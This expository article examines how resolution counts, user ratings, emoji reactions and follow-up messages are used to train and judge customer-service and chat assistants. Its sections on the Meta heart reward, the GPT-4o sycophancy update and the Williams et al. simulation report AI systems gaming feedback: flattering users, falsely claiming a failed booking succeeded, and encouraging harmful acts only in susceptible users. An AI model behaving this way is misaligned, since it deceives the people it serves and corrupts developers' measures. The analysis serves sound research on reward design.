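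Intercom says its pricing is based on the value Fin delivers. Charging per resolution gives Intercom more reason to solve problems than charging per message would, but it also gives it an interest in how it defines a resolution. Businesses can inspect every conversation they paid for, which limits how much Intercom can overcount. But they may not object to a generous count. A forum user who had run Fin at a software company wrote that he cared more about keeping questions away from staff ("deflection") than about resolving them.

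### One hundred conversations

Suppose an assistant handles 100 conversations under a rule like Fin's. Ten customers confirm that their problem is solved, 40 get what they need and leave without saying so, 20 leave silently without a solution, and 30 ask for a person. The rule counts the first 70 conversations as resolved, but the assistant solved the problem in 50.

The business then makes its staff harder to reach, perhaps by requiring a long form, and 15 of the 30 customers who wanted to reach a person give up. The count rises to 85, although the assistant has still solved only 50 problems and those 15 customers have lost the help that staff might have given them.

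A developer might try to correct for this by giving silence less credit. At the start, 40 of the 60 silent customers had their answer, so counting each silence as two thirds of a resolution gives 10 + 40 = 50, which is correct. After the change there are 75 silent customers, and the same discount gives 60, which is too high because the share of them who had their answer has fallen from 67% to 53%. The discount was accurate only for the conditions in which the developer measured it, and a model trained on the count could change those conditions even without a form. It might learn to suggest one more thing to try whenever a customer seems about to ask for a person, or to end a doubtful answer so confidently that the customer is reluctant to argue.

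Counting only confirmed resolutions gives 10 both before and after the change, so this trick gains nothing. But that count leaves out 40 of the 50 successes, and the assistant could raise it by asking everyone whether the answer had helped. People also say thanks before they have tried the advice.

### Customers who come back

A *repeat-contact window* is a period during which the developer treats a customer's return as evidence that the problem wasn't solved. Intercom's deduction works this way, but only for returns to the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked Intercom's forum how often customers whose conversations Fin had counted as resolved later emailed, phoned or started a new chat, and whether the figure was nearer 2% or 20%. Nobody who replied had measured it.

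Another user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. Most of those customers had not followed Fin's directions or had disliked a correct answer. That is far better than the photo-booth company's result. However, someone reading the transcripts can identify only the customers who showed they were struggling, because those who quietly gave up look the same as those who were satisfied. A customer who couldn't follow the directions also still has the problem, even if Fin wasn't at fault.

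The forum users also worked out how to check whether customers came back. A business exports the resolved conversations, matches the customers against its email and phone records, and flags anyone who contacted it again within 72 hours or seven days. It then reads a sample to separate old problems from new ones. Several people in the discussion, including evidueMaker, were building or selling audit tools, so they had a reason to find the problem important, but the method doesn't depend on their products.

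In the example, suppose that of the 20 customers who originally left without a solution, 5 return to the same conversation, 5 make contact some other way within a week, and 10 never come back. Of the 15 who later give up on reaching a person, 5 phone within the week and 10 don't return.

| Measure | Before staff became harder to reach | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the assistant solved | 50 | 50 |
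| Confirmed or silent | 70 | 85 |
| Minus returns to the same conversation | 65 | 80 |
| Minus returns by any route within a week | 60 | 70 |

Matching customers across every channel removes more of the error than Intercom's deduction does, but the measure still shows a ten-point improvement that didn't happen. The customers it misses may have bought a replacement or decided that another attempt isn't worth the trouble. Others write from a different email address, so the match fails. The correction also weakens as service gets worse, because customers are less likely to try again when a business is hard to contact.

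The window also causes some solved problems to be counted as unsolved. If 4 of the 50 customers with solved problems write again within the week about something new, an automatic match deducts them too, and the last row becomes 56 and 66. The 56 is closer to 50 only because two errors partly cancel. A longer window would bring in more of these unrelated questions.

Some failures don't lead to repeat contact within any reasonable window. If Fin tells a customer that a refund is on its way but the payment system never issues it, the customer may thank Fin and not check a bank statement for a month. For such cases, one forum user recommended comparing resolved conversations with payment records, the same end-state check that simulated tasks use.

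### The figures for Fin Apex

Intercom has trained its own language models, called Apex, for Fin. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announces Apex 1.0 and describes a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Fin also claims that Apex has a resolution rate 2.8% higher than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the help-centre definition, both figures include customers who simply left.

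Fin reports that Apex 2.0 gets 8.6% more *confirmed* resolutions than Apex 1.0, and that a related model for multi-step procedures gets 15% more than Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Confirmed resolutions are a stricter measure, because the customer has to write that the answer helped. But the percentages are relative, so if 10 customers in 100 confirm, an 8.6% increase is less than one extra customer. A model would also get more confirmations if it asked for them more often. Fin also reports 16.5% fewer hallucinations for Apex 2.0, which makes a real improvement more plausible, though all of these figures are the company's measurements of its own product.

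The choice of unit could make a large difference. One business on Intercom's forum reported in 2025 that its confirmed rate had reached almost 30%, while Fin's reported average for all resolutions is now 76%. The figures come from different periods, and one business may not be typical. But if its rate is close to typical, the customer simply stopped replying in most of the Fin conversations counted as resolved.

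The company has disclosed little about how these labels are used in training. Fin announced early on that it would train models in-house to learn from every successful resolution. It now describes its training data as de-identified records of past conversations, and VentureBeat reported that Apex 1.0 was trained with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". These descriptions leave open whether an assumed resolution is rewarded and how the system treats a customer who later returns. If silence is rewarded the same as a solved problem, training would favour the change that moved the example from 70 to 85.

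### A robot that learned from goodbyes

A goodbye is less ambiguous than silence, and companion apps try to delay it because it ends the session. A guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall instead learned to end conversations politely during part of an experiment. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put the robot, a 28-centimetre humanoid called Sota, beside the mall's floor map for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters, and a GPT-4 model wrote its replies.

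The robot could speak slowly, at normal speed or fast, and its replies could be concise or detailed, which made six styles. Three separate runs used three different definitions of success:

- the visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7;
- the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks;
- the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched by camera and voted on each encounter as soon as it ended.

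The system chose styles by *Thompson sampling*. It kept a record of each style's successes and failures and turned that record into a probability distribution over the style's true success rate. Before each encounter, it drew one random value from each distribution and used the style with the highest value. A style with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen sometimes, while a style that keeps failing is soon hardly ever chosen. The system was supposed to try every style five times before sampling began, but some of those trials are missing from the run that rewarded two turns.

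The table gives each style's success rate and number of encounters in each run.

| Style | High rating | Farewell or thanks | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% of 44 | 33% of 96 | 60% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 49% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63% of 98 | 39% of 148 | 56% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 61% of 240 | 36% of 105 | 50% of 18 |
| Fast, concise | 38% of 16 | 39% of 114 | 44% of 27 |
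| Fast, detailed | 56% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 60% of 117 |

Ratings favoured normal speed, whether the speech was concise or detailed. The reward for closing favoured the normal, concise style, though three other styles came within six points. The reward for two turns favoured slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech. The robot used the slow, concise style in 42% of encounters when it was rewarded for two turns and in 9% when rewarded for ratings.

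The two zeros for closing are weak evidence for Song and colleagues' suggestion that detailed replies prevented a clean ending. The normal, detailed style closed 36% of its conversations, about the same share as the concise styles. The zeros rest on only nine and eight encounters, and the method makes such results more likely. A style that really closes 36% of conversations has about an 11% chance of failing in all of its first five trials, after which Thompson sampling rarely tries it again. The researchers also ran 450 encounters in which they used all six styles about equally, and the two styles that had scored zero closed 29% and 47% of those conversations. Most of these encounters took place on holidays, when the visitors were different, so they don't give the correct rates for the main experiment, but they show that conversations with detailed replies at those speeds can end in a goodbye.

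The comparison between rewards is also limited because each reward had only one run, with its own visitors, and a second run might have settled on another style. People on their own gave lower ratings than groups, and their encounters were more likely to end in a farewell with the normal, concise style than with the slow, concise one. In crowds, the normal, detailed style and the fast, concise style did worse at reaching two turns. Song and colleagues tested many such combinations, some with very few encounters, so these patterns are tentative.

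The researchers applied all three definitions of success to the 450 evenly divided encounters, so the results also show how often satisfied visitors leave without a goodbye. Visitors gave a high rating 261 times, but only 166 conversations ended with a farewell or thanks. At least 95 people, about one in five, liked the conversation but left without saying either. None of the three rewards depended on whether a visitor who had asked for directions found the shop.

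## Ratings and other satisfaction that users state

A developer can ask users what they think instead of inferring it from their actions or silence. Ratings are the only signal in which users state their judgement directly. Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, some chat apps let people react with an emoji, and customer-service software often asks for one to five stars or a short survey at the end.

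Users' stated satisfaction can differ from what their behaviour suggests. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared more than two million survey answers on a commercial recommendation platform with how much of each item the person had finished. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more, but satisfaction still varied a great deal among people who had finished about the same share. A platform that recorded only completion would therefore have treated many satisfied and dissatisfied people alike.

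### From clicks to a reward model

To turn thumbs into a reward, the developer labels each rated reply *y* = 1 for a thumbs-up and *y* = 0 for a thumbs-down. The reward model then learns to predict *p*, the chance of a thumbs-up, from the conversation and the reply. Training minimises

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

If the model predicts a 0.9 probability that the user liked the reply, the loss is about 0.11 if the user did like it and about 2.30 if the user disliked it, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

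Paid annotators usually compare two replies to the same request, which makes it easier to learn what a better reply looks like. When users click to rate single replies, one person rates a birthday poem and another rates tax advice, and the model may learn only that people like birthday poems. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested how much this matters in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They took a public set of paired comparisons and randomly discarded one reply from each pair, leaving single replies labeled good or bad. A reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs. However, every reply in that experiment had a label, whereas real users choose which replies to rate.

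### Three questions behind one click

A thumbs-up could mean that the task is done, that the reply was pleasant or that the user would come back. These often go together, but an assistant trained on ratings will learn to produce replies where they don't. The table gives plausible answers to three survey questions in four invented cases.

| What happened | Is your problem solved? | How did we do? | Would you use this again? |
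|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant patiently suggested printer fixes, and none worked | No | Well | Perhaps |
| It correctly explained that a ticket doesn't qualify for a refund | Yes or no | Badly | Yes |
| It fixed a spreadsheet but was condescending | Yes | Badly | No |
| It wrongly announced that a refund was on its way | Yes | Well | Yes |

"Is your problem solved?" comes closest to measuring resolution, but the traveller whose ticket doesn't qualify could answer either way, because they got an answer but no money. "Did you get a clear answer to your question?" would suit that case better. "How did we do?" also invites opinions about the company's prices and rules, which the assistant can't change. The mall robot that learned from visitors' ratings had a reward of this kind, since people rated the conversation and not the directions.

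No wording helps people who answer before they know the outcome, such as the customer waiting for a refund that will never arrive.

A developer can measure how much the wording of a question changes users' answers. For flight changes, the developer could ask half the users whether the problem is solved and the other half how the assistant did, then compare both sets of answers with the booking records. The better question is the one whose answers match the records more often, though this comparison works only for tasks that leave a record.

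Companies also can't easily tie a survey rating to a particular interaction, because it usually covers a whole series of them, according to *Surveys Without Questions* by Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020). The researchers, mostly from Adobe, estimated ratings from people's clicks, without training on any survey data. Their estimates predicted purchases better than customers' actual ratings did. This counts against using surveys to predict who will buy, but less against using them to learn who got what they came for, because a satisfied customer may have no reason to buy anything.

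### Who answers

Most people never rate anything, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 700 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the other 300 leave ratings that reflect their satisfaction, the developer receives 14 good ratings and 18 bad ones. Only about 44% of the ratings are good, even though 70% of users are satisfied.

The standard correction, *inverse propensity weighting*, divides each rating by the chance that such a user would leave one. Here, that gives 14/0.02 = 700 satisfied users and 18/0.06 = 300 dissatisfied ones, which restores the true figure of 70%. But the developer can't observe these two response rates. The developer knows that 32 of 1,000 people answered, but not how many of the 968 who didn't were satisfied. Dividing all the ratings by the overall response rate of 3.2% gives 44% again.

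In practice, developers estimate response rates from what they can see, such as session length. The next table splits the same 1,000 people into short and long sessions and keeps the response rates at 2% and 6%.

| Sessions | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Satisfied, according to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 short | 500 | 100 | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 400 long | 200 | 200 | 4 | 12 | 25% |

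If the developer weights each group by its true size, the estimate is 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 25% = 47.5%, hardly better than 44%. Weighting assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If that had been true, and 2% of everyone had answered after short sessions and 6% after long ones, the raw ratings would have shown 61% and the weighted ones exactly 70%. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which situation applies. One way to find out is to pay a random sample of the users who didn't answer to do so.

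A constant bias does less harm when a developer compares two versions of an assistant, because the version with more satisfied users still gets the better score. The comparison becomes misleading when a version changes which users answer. If a new model apologizes so much that only 3% of disappointed users complain, the developer receives 14 good ratings and 9 bad ones. The score rises from 44% to 61%, although the same 700 people are satisfied. Training on ratings would reward this change as much as a real improvement.

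### Predicting the missing answers

Recommender systems have the same shortage of answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) lists weighting and *imputation* as two established responses. Imputation means training a model to predict the answers that people didn't give. Christakopoulou and colleagues used it to build a reward, which they first described in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022).

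Their platform sends surveys uniformly to all users and asks them to rate one recently viewed item on a scale. About 2% respond, and each response covers only that item, so only about one in thousands of recorded interactions has an answer. If the researchers had simply added the answers to the reward, nearly every recommendation would have earned the same reward as before.

They used one neural network with two outputs. Its shared layers summarise what a person has viewed and the context, such as the time of day and the type of device. From this summary, one output chooses what to recommend, and the other predicts how the person would rate each item. The reward for a recommendation is

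*r* = *f*(*r*ᵤ, *r*ₑ)

where *r*ᵤ is the predicted rating, *r*ₑ measures engagement, such as time spent, and *f* combines the two, for example by adding or multiplying them. The survey answers train only the part that predicts ratings. The researchers blocked them from changing the shared layers, which learn from the far more plentiful data on viewing.

In a live A/B test, Christakopoulou and colleagues compared the new recommender with one trained only on engagement. They report a statistically significant rise in satisfying experiences and a fall in unsatisfying ones. Likes also rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although none of these was an explicit target. This makes it less likely that the recommender had merely learned to exploit errors in the predicted ratings.

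Imputation fills in missing ratings but doesn't remove the bias in who answers. It assumes that people who ignored the survey would have answered like respondents with similar histories. A model trained only on the 32 ratings above would predict that 44% of the users who didn't answer were satisfied too. Christakopoulou et al. (2020) treated this response bias as a separate problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*.

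The predictions would be less reliable for an assistant than for a recommender. A recommender chooses among existing items, many of which some people have rated. An assistant writes new text, so training can push it towards replies unlike any that users have rated, where the predictions are least reliable. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) collects data for a narrower version of the problem, pairing behaviour logs with explicit satisfaction scores for AI overviews, the summaries that search engines write in response to a query. The data come from a user study and a commercial search engine.

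### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained on a rarer signal, the heart (or "Love reaction") that users of Meta's AI chatbot can give a reply by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with *retention*, meaning that a user was active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. After controlling for first-day use, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both press hearts and return.

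The team labelled a million replies 1 if they got a heart and 0 if they didn't, choosing the sample so that 10% had hearts. They trained a small language model, the reward model, to predict the label. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score for replies to a fixed set of requests had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

The researchers next trained three versions of a larger model with reinforcement learning. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

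| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are so rare that even the larger gain is only 280 more per million prompts, from about 1,000 to 1,280. The smaller gain is about 97, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187. These intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned users at random but treated each prompt as independent, and one user can press many hearts. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so the 16% drop the paper reports is hard to interpret, though the score clearly fell.

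The most heavily trained version said goodbye too often, because users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. It said goodbye even to people who had just said hello, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many closing questions, such as whether the user needed anything else. Chai's label for continued conversation gave the last reply a zero, while hearts favoured replies that sounded like the last one, but neither signal depends on whether the task is done.

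A simple factorisation shows what went wrong:

P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(heart, if satisfied)

This assumes that only satisfied users press the button. If half of all replies satisfy users and 0.2% of satisfied users press it, 0.1% of replies get a heart. Replies that raise the 0.2% to 0.256% produce 28% more hearts without satisfying anyone new. Farewells probably work partly this way, since they come when people tend to press the button. But hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warmer tone, so some of the gain may be real.

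The signal has more serious problems on other tasks. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues concluded that the signal was probably useful only for tone and style. They settled on a lower weight for it to limit the farewells, and suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

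### The GPT-4o update

An experiment at Meta went no further than comical friendliness, but OpenAI released a model with a related fault to everyone. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

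OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. This early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

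The failure of the pre-release checks is better documented. The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' response.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, and its staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

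Ratings, side-by-side preferences and return visits all agreed, but OpenAI later judged them misleading. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems when flattery can raise all of them. The episode is also evidence against using return visits as a check on ratings, at least in a short test.

The added thumbs reward can't fully explain the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, before the reward was added, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic. However, OpenAI says it also uses thumbs more generally to shape its models.

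Since then, OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness. GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered people less, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people, and some of them protested. These users say clearly what they want, but their ratings can't show whether the model was good for them.

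### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI's update was bad for users in general, but a reward from ratings can also produce an assistant that treats almost everyone well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in simulation. A language model played the users and gave feedback, and the researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the best- and worst-rated conversations with its latest version.

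In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if there had been no error, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. A check of the final booking record would have caught the false claim of success, but users rewarded it with their ratings.

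In another setting, simulated users treated the assistant as a therapist and told it about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most gave good feedback for sound advice, but 2% gave good feedback for being encouraged to do it. The trained model encouraged those 2% and gave the others sound advice.

The assistant earns the most reward by giving each user the kind of reply they like. Suppose 98 of 100 users like only sound advice and the other 2 like only encouragement, and each user gives 1 point for a reply they like and −1 for one they dislike. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, while giving everyone encouragement earns −96. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it likes earns 100. A developer who watches only the average rating sees it rise slightly, from 0.96 to 1.

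The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the mixture, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on those tests.

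Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so their experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. Descriptions of these users also hinted that they were gullible, though the researchers report that the result holds without the hints. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

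Evidence from real users has since supported parts of this. The GPT-4o update showed that a deployed model can drift towards validating people while its ratings look good, though OpenAI's accounts don't suggest that it singled out particular users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They don't establish that ratings caused these crises, but so few cases would not noticeably change an average rating across hundreds of millions of users.

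### Approval and regret

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), compared ratings with signs of possible harm on a much larger scale. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do. Language models classified the conversations, and in a check, over 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of the human labels.

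Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common type, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

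Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, across subject areas. The share was also above average when people showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when people had acted against their own values or judgement, and these people often expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then felt it didn't sound like them.

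This pattern suggests that ratings reflect what users know when they rate. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that the belief is false, so the conversation seems helpful, while someone whose relationship has just suffered from a scripted message knows about the harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People also chose whether to rate. The share of risky conversations in the rated sample grew over the year, but this could be because better models make fewer simple mistakes, which leaves fewer ordinary complaints.

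The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would discourage disempowering replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, they had Claude write up to 32 replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies did not change much. A broader reward may therefore neither worsen the problem nor correct it.

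The regretted messages are also among the best arguments for ratings. If a person sends a drafted message word for word, an outcome label based on kept text would count it as a success. The failure was discovered only because the user reported it. The same applies to the teacher's letter to parents, since the teacher is the best judge of whether the tone is right.

Asking users for ratings later would give the developer better-informed answers. A developer could ask about a drafted message the next day, or about a refund once it should have arrived. But fewer people will answer by then, and those who do may be the ones with the strongest feelings.

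Ratings can also be useful without being a reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can read those conversations to find out what. As long as developers don't use the number of complaints to train the assistant or choose which version to release, the assistant gains nothing by talking people out of complaining.

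## What a user's next message says about the last answer

Many people judge an answer in their next message, without a button or survey to prompt them. They write "thanks", "that's wrong" or "I meant the other printer". A correction is worth the effort because it may get them a better reply. These messages cost a developer nothing to collect, and users can explain in them what was wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

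The last reply in a session has no next message to show whether it worked, yet it often determines whether the task was resolved. In the refund session, the traveller's rephrased question shows that the first answer failed, but no message follows the second answer, which also failed. In the spreadsheet session, no message follows the reply that finished the job.

### Five kinds of reaction

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' reactions into five categories. One of the researchers looked for these reactions in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found 101 cases in 77 of the conversations.

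| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Approves or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The researchers treat the first four categories as negative, so complaints outnumber thanks by about ten to one. They don't find this surprising, since correcting a model may help the user and thanking it has less practical value.

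They then had an open model, Mixtral, search for the same reactions. It flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 that the researcher had found, so its precision was 43% and its recall 58%. It never confused praise with complaint, but it often chose the wrong kind of complaint. Its confidence ratings didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its findings. The method produced about 174,000 labels for the whole collection. At 43% precision, more than half of them would not match a person's judgement, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider many of the mismatches debatable.

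To test the labels, they fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned version to the original in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, the originals had not been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would help them. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen replies instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised replies. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on conversations of any kind, and selecting the praised replies added about three percentage points.

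### Rubrics and a small classifier

Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted their categories from earlier research. SPUR, a method that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses a language model to derive categories from examples. According to *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), SPUR repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to generalise from conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This produces two *rubrics*, one listing signs of satisfaction and the other signs of dissatisfaction.

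A language model then checks new conversations against both lists. A prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) requires the model to give the numbers of the signs it found, a verdict, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, for a total between −100 and 100.

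The list of matched signs lets a developer see why a conversation got its score. But the original examples come from users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the rubrics may miss how other users express satisfaction. SPUR also has no neutral verdict, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) treated scores close to zero as neutral to compare it with other methods.

For WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues adapted SPUR's rubrics into nine signs of each kind:

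- **Satisfaction:** gratitude, learning, compliance, praise, personal details, humour, acknowledgement, positive closure and "getting there".
- **Dissatisfaction:** style, too little detail, lower quality, factual errors, requests for revision, negative feedback, unrealistic expectations, "ignored" and "no engagement".

Only some of these signals show whether the task was resolved. A user who jokes or mentions their children may just like the assistant, and one who says they are "getting there" hasn't finished the task.

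GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them and satisfaction in 5,447. Its labels matched those of human annotators more closely for satisfaction (κ = 0.69) than for dissatisfaction (κ = 0.50).

The researchers turned the complaints into pairs of replies for training. The worse reply in each pair was the one that drew the complaint, and GPT-4 wrote the better one after summarising what the user wanted. Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers. Again, much of the gain didn't depend on users. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when it was trained on GPT-4's choices between two answers to prompts from another dataset. With Qwen 2, this alternative did slightly better, at 40.6% against 39.4%.

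A company that labels every message as it arrives needs a cheaper model than GPT-4. Fin uses a small classifier called the Feedback Parser, built on ModernBERT, a model that classifies text instead of writing it. The parser labels a message as positive, negative or neither, and separately detects whether it contains a follow-up question and whether the conversation has ended. Separate labels are useful because a message like "Great, and how do I do that on my phone?" expresses approval and also asks a question. Fin claims the parser is as accurate as a large language model but gives no figure.

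### When a follow-up question is good news

After the first reply about the spreadsheet, the accountant asked about cells that had already changed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme could label this a request for clarification, which counts as a negative reaction, because the reply had left something out. *BoRP* (2026) rates user acceptance on a five-point scale. The same question would probably score 4, because a user who asks a logically related question has accepted the answer and is building on it. Both labels are defensible here because the assistant's advice was correct but the task wasn't finished.

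Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same discrepancy between their own labels and those of their extraction model. A user told a chatbot they wanted to know how it worked, received a general description, and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. The model labelled the second message a request for clarification, while the researcher had considered it a new request.

Changes of subject are at least as hard to label as thanks, and far more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Excluding the first message of each conversation, about 55% were new requests, 36% were further attempts with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without feedback, and under 2% were praise. But the new requests include substantial reformulations of the old one, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues count as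 a sign of failure. The traveller's rephrased question could fit either category.

*BoRP* gives an unrelated new topic a neutral score of 3. This is a sensible default because users may change topics either when an answer worked or when it failed. A teacher who moves from a quiz to a letter probably has a usable quiz, while a student who asks about a printer and then about a copy shop's opening hours probably still has no working printer. A developer can also look for signs that the user relied on the earlier answer. "Turn that table into a chart" is better evidence that the table was right than another question about the same subject.

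A developer who only wants to learn a user's general preferences can get around this ambiguity by averaging over many sessions. Because a single follow-up may advance the task instead of revising the answer, *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's internal activity changes between its first reply and its reply after feedback, then averages that change over many sessions with the same person. The average should reflect lasting preferences, such as shorter answers or more derivations, and the system adds it to the model's activity when the person asks something new. A language model that played 40 users preferred the adjusted replies. However, the average can't show whether a particular answer solved the user's problem.

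### Training on what the message says

Labeling a follow-up such as "could you add some figures?" only as negative feedback discards what the user asked for. Jin and colleagues use the request itself in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). When a user asks for changes, the model rewrites its earlier reply to take them into account. Training then makes the rewrite more likely, and the earlier reply less likely, in response to the original request. The model also sees a summary of the user's preferences from past conversations, and a reward model filters out rewrites that score lower than the earlier reply.

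The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. They also ran a control in which the model wrote its second attempt without seeing the first reply or the user's reaction.

| Win rate or score | Before training | New attempt without feedback | Rewrite with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real WildChat conversations | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
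| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

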